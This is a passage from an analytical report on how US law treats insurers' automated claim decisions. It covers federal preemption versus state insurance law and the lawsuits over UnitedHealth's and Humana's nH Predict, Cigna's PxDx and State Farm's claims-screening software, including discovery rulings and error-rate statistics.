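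Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to persist but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Why insurance law has more protection

If Congress passed a law that barred states from regulating AI and did not mention insurance, it would override a state's general AI laws but probably not its laws on insurers' use of AI. The McCarran-Ferguson Act shields state insurance law from federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance, a protection lawyers call reverse preemption.

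The act also defeats the task force's argument that a state law interferes with interstate commerce. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that McCarran-Ferguson had removed all Commerce Clause limits on states' power to regulate and tax the business of insurance. Kathleen Birrane, a lawyer at DLA Piper, therefore expected the order to have little effect on state rules aimed only at AI in insurance. Her main concern was action by Congress (Birrane, 2025, *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers*).

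The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect state insurance laws from claims that they violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 1985, in *Metropolitan Life v. Ward*, the Supreme Court ruled on that ground against an Alabama tax that favored local insurers. JD Supra's *Trump's AI Order and McCarran-Ferguson* therefore goes too far in concluding that the act will block any federal challenge to state insurance laws that conflict with federal AI policy.

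In the x.AI case, the Justice Department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes violates equal protection because it forces companies to take race and sex into account when they build models. Sullivan & Cromwell warn that insurance rules with similar duties could face the same challenge. Colorado's draft test looks the most exposed, because it would make insurers estimate applicants' race and fix any model that failed. The state could reply that measuring a racial gap is different from treating people differently by race, and that its statute forbids only outcomes that go beyond what the insurance practice justifies. The courts have not settled this question. The traditional rule that prices must match expected cost does not raise the equal protection issue.

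The protection also covers only laws that a state enacted to regulate the business of insurance, so a general AI act that applies to insurers, landlords and employers is less likely to qualify. It does not stop the federal government from attaching conditions to broadband grants.

Congress can also legislate on insurance directly. In 2026 a House committee considered a draft that would override state privacy laws for insurers, and the NAIC opposed it. A federal AI law that named insurance could also override state laws, depending on its wording. Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes* points out that states' versions of the NAIC bulletin rest on laws that are not about AI, so a ban on state AI laws might miss them. An insurer might then no longer have to keep the inventory of models that Colorado requires, but still be liable for an inaccurate denial letter.

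### One national standard or fifty

Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. Supporters argue that differing rules raise the cost of compliance and slow American companies in competing with China. The argument has some force in insurance, where a national health insurer has to follow different state laws on who may deny care, and Colorado and New York test for discrimination in different ways. *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* (Recamara, 2025) reported that insurance industry groups and state lawmakers disagreed about the order.

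The NAIC opposes federal preemption. In a letter to congressional leaders a week before the order, NAIC (2025) argued that earlier proposals defined AI so broadly that they covered the spreadsheets insurers use to set rates, so a moratorium on state AI rules could stop regulators from reviewing prices even where no AI was involved. It asked Congress to reject a moratorium or at least exempt insurance explicitly. Without an exemption, it expected state laws to survive under McCarran-Ferguson, but only after a period of uncertainty in the courts.

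The letter overstates the strength of the existing system when it describes the model bulletin as "requiring" AI governance programs, because the bulletin only sets expectations. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) describes state supervision of AI as "highly coordinated and consistent," but 22 states had neither the bulletin nor their own rules in May.

Supporters of a national standard have not proposed one for insurance. The White House recommendations contain nothing specific to claims review, according to KFF. If Congress preempted the state health laws on the basis of those recommendations, patients in state-regulated plans would lose the requirement that a clinician make the decision and get no federal equivalent.

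State legislators sided with the NAIC in April, when NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026) cited McCarran-Ferguson in support of state control. Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, wants the NAIC to go further and write an AI model law, which he told S&P Global was important for preserving state regulation (Ross, 2026).

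### The same denial under three plans

Suppose the driver lives in California and her surgeon asks for approval of the shoulder operation. The plan's software compares her with past patients, most of whom recovered with physiotherapy, and recommends a denial. A clerk sends the letter without opening her records, which show that she has already had four months of physiotherapy with no improvement. The table shows how the law would treat the denial under each type of plan. (For Medicare Advantage, assume that she is 67.)

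| | State-regulated plan | Private employer's self-funded plan | Medicare Advantage plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the software | It must use her own clinical information and may not deny care | None specific to AI | The plan may not use software that ignores her circumstances |
| Who must be involved in a denial | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make it | Federal law requires a "full and fair" review | A healthcare professional must review it |
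| Is this denial lawful? | No | Probably not, but she would have to argue that the review was unfair | No |
| Where she can appeal outside the plan | Independent external review | Independent external review | Medicare's appeals process |
| Who supervises the plan | The state | The US Labor Department | The federal Medicare agency |

The operation and the software are the same in each case, but she has to argue from a general standard only if her plan is self-funded. Her strongest evidence would be the unread records. She might not know they went unread, because the letter would probably say only that the surgery was not medically necessary.

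The differences shrink if a physician reads the file, considers the surgeon's reasons and still denies coverage. That denial could be lawful under all three plans, and her best option would be to contest the medical judgment on appeal.

One company may run the same software for all three plans. It could send only the California and Medicare requests to clinicians, or it could send every proposed denial to a clinician, which would be simpler and would honor the 2025 pledge if the company had signed it. The driver would have to ask her employer's benefits office whether her plan was self-funded to find out which regulator to call.

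## What have the disputes over automated denials shown?

Patients and homeowners have brought four prominent lawsuits over automated claims decisions. UnitedHealth and Humana face suits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care. Cigna faces one over PxDx, software its physicians allegedly used to deny claims in batches. State Farm faces one over software that allegedly slowed Black homeowners' claims.

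By autumn 2026 no court had decided whether any of these systems caused wrongful denials. The rulings mostly concern which legal claims can go ahead and which internal records the insurers must hand over. None of the systems is a language model. nH Predict is a predictive model, PxDx applies rules, and the State Farm plaintiffs describe models that predict which insurance claims need scrutiny.

### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

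Older patients often move from a hospital to a skilled nursing facility. Medicare pays for the stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, in practice, can get it only in such a facility. A Medicare Advantage plan therefore keeps checking whether the patient still qualifies. UnitedHealth's plans have used naviHealth for these checks since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

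nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much function she will regain, what help she will need afterward and how likely she is to return to the hospital. UnitedHealth described the review process to the court in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay.
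2. The coordinator sets dates for reviewing the stay, with nH Predict's estimate as one aid.
3. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician.
4. The physician, whom naviHealth calls a medical director, decides whether to stop coverage.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in all. UnitedHealth says that coordinators cannot deny coverage, and that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. This account is based on sworn declarations that have not yet been tested at trial.

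The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, who sued in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians. By September 2025 the parties had not agreed on any facts, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2025).

Even if UnitedHealth's account is correct, nH Predict can affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same pace, but the tool estimates 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator schedules their reviews around those dates, one patient faces a possible denial a week before the other. Coordinators may ignore the estimates, so it would help to know how often they do.

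In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of an implied duty of good faith, which forbids one party to deprive the other of what the contract promises. Both depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can judge whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

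UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The magistrate judge refused in September 2025. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reported that she expected splitting discovery to cause delays and duplicate litigation.

### What the Senate findings add

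In October 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee published a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. In an *Order* (2026) of March 9, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota wrote that the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

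The increase in the denial rate is a good reason to investigate, and the judge used it to justify releasing records from before 2019. But it does not show that nH Predict caused the denials, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff, training and procedures at the same time as the tool, and any of these could have raised the rate.

Comparing types of facility could help separate the causes. naviHealth also reviews stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If denials rose just as much there, the tool would be an unlikely explanation. This comparison may be harder to make because the court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies at those facilities, on the grounds that the tool was not in use there.

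UnitedHealth has also said that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023. If the tool had been raising denials of admission to nursing facilities, the denial rate might have fallen afterward. But federal regulators issued their rule on algorithms the same year, so a fall could have had more than one cause.

### The same tool at Humana

naviHealth also works for other insurers. In December 2023 two Humana members sued in Kentucky, alleging in *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) that Humana used nH Predict to override the judgment of patients' own doctors. Their case is *Barrows v. Humana*.

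Humana asked the court to dismiss the patients' lawsuit. In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the case proceed without requiring the patients to finish Medicare's appeals process first, according to DistilINFO, a health industry news site. In the parties' *Rule 26F Report* (2025), a plan for the rest of the case, Humana said that physicians, not nH Predict, had decided each case. It still argues that federal law overrides the remaining claims, which include fraud.

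Humana's main argument against a class action is that each patient's case is different, so a court would have to read each patient's medical records and the nH Predict tool's output to find out whether anything harmed them. The argument is strong if the question is whether each denial was wrong. But if the question is whether Humana had a general practice of letting the tool decide, the same evidence could answer it for every patient. The plaintiffs' chances of winning as a class therefore depend partly on finding evidence of such a practice.

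The vendor holds some of that evidence. The parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026) records that the plaintiffs served a subpoena on naviHealth, which responded with objections and answers. Humana sought documents from three former naviHealth employees whom the plaintiffs had identified. An insurer that rents a language model could also face a legal dispute over records that another company holds.

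### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The plaintiffs in both cases allege that nH Predict is wrong about 90% of the time. The figure still circulates widely. In September, Potter (2026) responded to social media posts that presented it as breaking news, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal. The Humana plaintiffs put the share who do at "roughly 0.2%," according to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*. For 10,000 denials, the two figures give the following results.

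| Outcome | Denials | Was the denial wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient appealed and won | 18 | Yes |
| Patient appealed and lost | 2 | No |
| Patient did not appeal | 9,980 | Unknown |

The error rate is 18 ÷ 10,000, or 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, and 9,998 ÷ 10,000, or 99.98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range.

Neither extreme is plausible. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%. But people who have just left a hospital may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can, so many wrong denials could remain among the 9,980. Appeals are also an imperfect test of whether the plan made a mistake. A patient can win because her doctor sends records that the plan did not have when it denied coverage.

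An insurer that loses 18 of 20 appeals should check a sample of its other denials. It could draw 400 of its 10,000 denials at random and have independent clinicians review each file as it stood on the day of the decision. The clinicians should apply Medicare's criteria without seeing nH Predict's estimate, and the insurer should mix in some approved stays so that they do not know which decision they are checking. If they found 80 wrong denials, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about four points at 95% confidence. That would mean roughly 1,600 to 2,400 wrong denials among the 10,000, whereas the appeals alone show only that the number is between 18 and 9,998.

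The sample would measure errors in the plan's denials, not in the number of days nH Predict estimates. To test the tool, the clinicians would have to judge how many days each patient needed. The actual length of stay is a poor substitute, because patients often leave when the plan stops paying. If nH Predict estimates 17 days for a patient who needs 25, and she goes home when the plan stops paying on day 17, the record will make the estimate look exactly right. If naviHealth then used that record to update the tool, the estimate for the next patient would also be too low.

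### Cigna's batch denials

ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. No court has made a finding on these figures.

The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is simpler than nH Predict because it only checks whether the treatment on a claim matches the diagnosis. If a doctor orders a vitamin test for a tired patient, and tiredness is not on the insurer's list of reasons for that test, the software flags the claim for denial. It applies the rule the same way every time, but it cannot take account of anything in the patient's chart that would justify the test.

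Physicians could average 1.2 seconds per claim and still review some files. If they spent 100 seconds on one claim in every hundred and a fifth of a second on each of the others, the average would be about 1.2 seconds, but nearly all the patients would have had no real review.

In July 2023 patients sued Cigna in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they described their case as a challenge to denials "en masse without meaningful medical review." Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) includes a claim for benefits under ERISA.

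The case has shrunk since then. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that Judge Dale Drozd rejected some claims as too late. After Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, he also held that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs.

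The ruling on standing shows how hard it is for a patient to know which system handled her claim. A denial letter gives a reason but may not name the software, so a plaintiff can spend months suing over a tool before the insurer produces evidence that it used something else. Insurers have the records that would settle the question at the start, and a rule requiring them to name the tool in the letter would help both sides.

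Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Another proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut. The parties in the two cases use the same search terms to find documents and question each Cigna witness only once.

### State Farm and the screening of home claims

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that State Farm took longer to process their claims, demanded more paperwork and provided less coverage, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *Illinois Court Dismisses Some But Not All Causes of Action Against Insurer* (2023).

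In their complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, the homeowners attribute the difference to software that sorts claims by how much attention they need. They allege that it sends simple claims down a "low touch" or "no touch" route and complex or possibly fraudulent ones down a "high touch" route, and that it relies on data that act as proxies for race, including biometric data. They make these allegations "on information and belief," meaning they suspect the system works this way but have not seen it.

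In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the homeowners' race discrimination suit against State Farm proceed but dismissed some of their claims under the Fair Housing Act. She found that they had plausibly alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

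Plausibility is a low standard, and the homeowners still have to prove that the software is linked to the disparities. Adjusters might treat Black claimants differently even without the software, or Black homeowners might have more of the kinds of damage that take longer to assess. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need data on individual claims, including the route the software assigned, the type and size of the loss, the days to payment and the owner's race. The homeowners' case would be much stronger if similar claims took longer only when the software had sent them to the high-touch route, and it sent Black owners' claims there more often.

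In January 2025 the court denied the homeowners' motion to compel State Farm to produce more information and granted the company a protective order (Haska and Younas, case summary of *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*). State Farm faces a similar suit in Alabama, where two elderly, disabled homeowners allege that it scrutinized their claims more heavily because of their race and disabilities (Romero, *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*, October 2025).

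### Where the cases stand

The plaintiffs in the three health cases want to represent everyone the systems affected, so their next major step is class certification, when a judge decides whether one lawsuit can cover all of those people. The Humana dates come from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026), and the UnitedHealth dates come from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The two sides proposed the Cigna dates, subject to the judge's approval.

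| Case | What remains in dispute | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Contract and good faith claims | Plaintiffs' expert evidence due October 14 |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | Fraud and other claims | Class certification motion due October 15; written arguments continue to April 2027 |
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | Benefits claims of two named patients | Class certification motion proposed for October 29; trial set for November 30, 2027, under the existing schedule |
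| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Some Fair Housing Act claims | Parties still exchanging evidence in February |

The UnitedHealth case will be about three and a half years old when the Humana court has all the written arguments on class certification. Neither schedule is unusual for a class action, but insurers can replace a claims system several times in that period, so the systems a court eventually judges may no longer be in use.

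### What must a policyholder prove?

Suppose the Connecticut driver's car insurer owes her $3,700 for the crash after her deductible, but its software sets the payment at $1,500. She can win a breach of contract claim by proving that the policy covered the damage and that the insurer underpaid her by $2,200. She does not need to show how the insurer calculated the payment, so its use of software hardly matters to her claim.

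A bad faith claim is harder to prove than a claim for the unpaid benefit alone, but it can be worth more because many states let a policyholder recover other losses and sometimes punitive damages. A common test requires her to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its position and knew or recklessly disregarded that. Other states require only that the insurer acted unreasonably. An honest mistake does not generally amount to bad faith.

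This claim depends heavily on how the insurer used the software. If the model made one odd error and the adjuster reasonably missed it, the driver probably has only a contract claim. If the insurer's own tests had shown that the model undervalued a third of repairs, and the insurer kept using it uncorrected, she would have good evidence of recklessness.

It is safer for an insurer to test a system that decides thousands of claims, correct the errors and pay the customers they affected, even though a bad test result could end up in court. An insurer that never tests such a system risks looking reckless, especially if its state has issued the NAIC bulletin.

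The UnitedHealth plaintiffs' original claims included insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, but the court dismissed that claim in its ruling on federal law. No equivalent of the Medicare Act protects car and home insurers from state bad faith law.

The surviving contract claim depends on what UnitedHealth promised. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), written by two lawyers for insurers' benefit, attributes the broad exchange of evidence in the case to plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. An insurer could respond by deleting such promises. This would help a health insurer in California little, because state law requires a licensed professional to make the denial anyway. It would help a car insurer more, since no state law appears to require a person to decide, and many policies may never have promised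 that a person would.

The plaintiffs also want damages that do not depend on proving each denial wrong. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members paid for a plan with review by clinicians and got a less valuable one, so the damages would be the difference in price. If the promised review was worth $5 a month, for example, 100,000 members would have overpaid by $6 million a year. The theory suits a class action because the same calculation applies to every member. An expert would still have to estimate the price of clinician review, which no insurer sells separately.

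UnitedHealth's defense is the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not recalculate prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage plans submit their bids to the federal Medicare agency. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defense more than a year after the deadline, but the magistrate judge allowed it on September 1, 2026. The plaintiffs also cite a 2023 decision in a case against Illinois Farmers, in which the same Minnesota court found that the doctrine did not protect a practice Illinois Farmers had not disclosed to the regulator.

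Car and home insurers could try the same defense, since they file rates with state insurance departments. If courts followed the Illinois Farmers decision, the defense would be weaker for an insurer that had never told the department how its software handled claims.

### What insurers have to hand over

During discovery, each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents and answers. The March 2026 order in the UnitedHealth case is the most detailed ruling in these lawsuits on what a party must disclose about an automated system.

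| What the plaintiffs asked for | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Policies and staff training for claims at skilled nursing facilities, from 2017 | Granted |
| How nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Granted |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Refused |
| Savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital stays | Granted |
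| The companies' overall value, revenue and profits | Refused |
| Government investigations of nH Predict or of AI in these claims | Granted |
| Internal investigations of other algorithms | Refused |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Granted |
| Reviews of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and its members' names | Granted |

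UnitedHealth had argued that its policies before July 2019 were irrelevant because it was not yet using the tool. The judge disagreed because showing a change in practice requires records from before and after it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported that the company later needed an extra month, until April 29, to collect records going back nearly nine years.

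The plaintiffs are trying to prove that the company let a tool decide. Emails, training slides and performance targets are better evidence of that than source code, so the refusal to release the code matters less than it may appear. The tool's formula and inputs would matter much more in a discrimination case such as *Huskey*.

Attorneys at Cohen Ziffer, in Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, advise policyholders to seek an AI system's training data, because software designed to optimize payouts may support a bad faith claim. This is good advice when the insurer trained the model on its own settlements, since a model trained on years of underpayment would have learned to underpay. It is less useful when the insurer licensed a language model from another company, because the model's general training text would probably reveal nothing about the insurer's intentions.

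The prompt would be more revealing. An instruction to "look for grounds to reduce payment" would be strong evidence of what the insurer wanted. A prompt is more like staff training material than a system rule, because it tells the model how to handle a claim, as a manual tells an adjuster. In the Minnesota case, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce its training documents. An insurer might still argue that a prompt is one of the system's "rules," which the order did not let the plaintiffs have.

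### The defense that a person decided

UnitedHealth and Humana both argue that physicians made the denials. If the evidence supports this, the claims against UnitedHealth could fail, because the plan documents promised decisions by clinicians. It would not show that the denials were medically right, but the court does not have to decide that to rule on the contract claims.

One way to test whether nH Predict's estimates influenced denials is to compare the day coverage ended with the day the tool estimated. If the two were no more than a day apart in 800 of 1,000 denials, that would suggest the estimates influenced the decisions. But the tool may be accurate, or coordinators may have scheduled reviews around the estimated day, leaving physicians few other occasions to end coverage.

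A better test would vary the estimate while holding the patient's condition constant, like the experiment suggested earlier for measuring whether adjusters defer to a model. A court is unlikely to order such an experiment, but an expert witness could look for patients in similar condition who happened to receive different estimates.

Performance targets are another kind of evidence. If naviHealth rated coordinators on how closely their patients' stays matched the estimates, they would have had a reason to refer patients to a physician around the estimated day. The records on coordinators' evaluation and pay, which must be produced under the order, should show whether naviHealth rated them this way.

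In the Cigna case, the plaintiffs accept that physicians took part but dispute whether a physician who denies claims in bulk has reviewed them. A physician's signature therefore helps Cigna less than it would help UnitedHealth, and the time and attention the physician gave each claim matter more.

### What carries over to language models

Many of the lessons concern the insurer's conduct and apply to any software. An insurer that promises review by a person can face a contract claim if a language model does the review instead. The rate at which its denials are reversed on appeal will not measure the model's accuracy. The insurer may also have to show years later which claims the model handled, what the model produced and what the employee did with that output. After the rulings in *Kisting-Leung*, a log of which system processed each claim would be especially useful, because it could end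 a lawsuit early if the plaintiff is mistaken about which system was used.

Proving that a language model influenced a decision will probably be harder than proving that nH Predict did. nH Predict produces a number of days, which an expert can compare with the day coverage ended, but a language model's summary of a file contains no such number. If the summary left out the doctor's note that supported the Connecticut driver's claim, her lawyer would have to compare the summary with all 200 pages to find the omission, and then show that the adjuster had not read the note elsewhere.

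Language models could also make hasty review harder to detect. When a physician denies thousands of claims for the same reason in a few minutes, the pattern is visible in the records. A language model could write each patient a different letter citing her own test results and her doctor's notes. Each letter would seem to reflect individual review, even if no physician had opened the file. Patients' lawyers would then depend on the insurer's logs of the physician's work.
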